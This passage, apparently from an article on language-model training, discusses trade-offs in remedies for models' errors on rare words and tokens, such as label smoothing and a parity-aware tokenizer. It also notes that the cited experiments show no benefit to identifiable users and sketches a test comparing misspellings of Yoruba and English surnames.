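Some trade-offs would remain with any method. Raising "lynx" above its true probability leaves too little probability for the other words. A small model can store only a limited number of facts, so learning rare ones would presumably mean losing others. Adding entries for one language to a vocabulary of fixed size also means removing entries elsewhere, although the parity-aware tokenizer gave more entries to neglected languages with almost no loss of overall compression.

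The pushes on irrelevant tokens and Adam's bias are different, because they come from particular methods. The extra errors on rare words in Chung and Kim's experiment also do, at least partly. Reducing such errors need not make a model worse at common words, beyond removing any unfair advantage they had. Whether it does in practice depends on the remedy. On the tests that Diehl Martinez and colleagues used, a little label smoothing lowered scores by almost nothing, while a lot of Syntactic Smoothing lowered them by a few points.

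None of these experiments shows a benefit to identifiable users. Turumtaev's language has no speakers, the people in the Muon experiment are invented, and Kar's tokens are not words. Diehl Martinez and colleagues suspect that their method would help with the names of women and non-white people, but did not test this. MiniMax's repair comes closer because it restored a real singer's name and cleaned up answers in Japanese, but the company did not report whether the model got worse at anything else. A developer could test this for one group at a time by training a model with and without such a remedy, then counting how often each version misspells Yoruba surnames and how often it misspells English ones.
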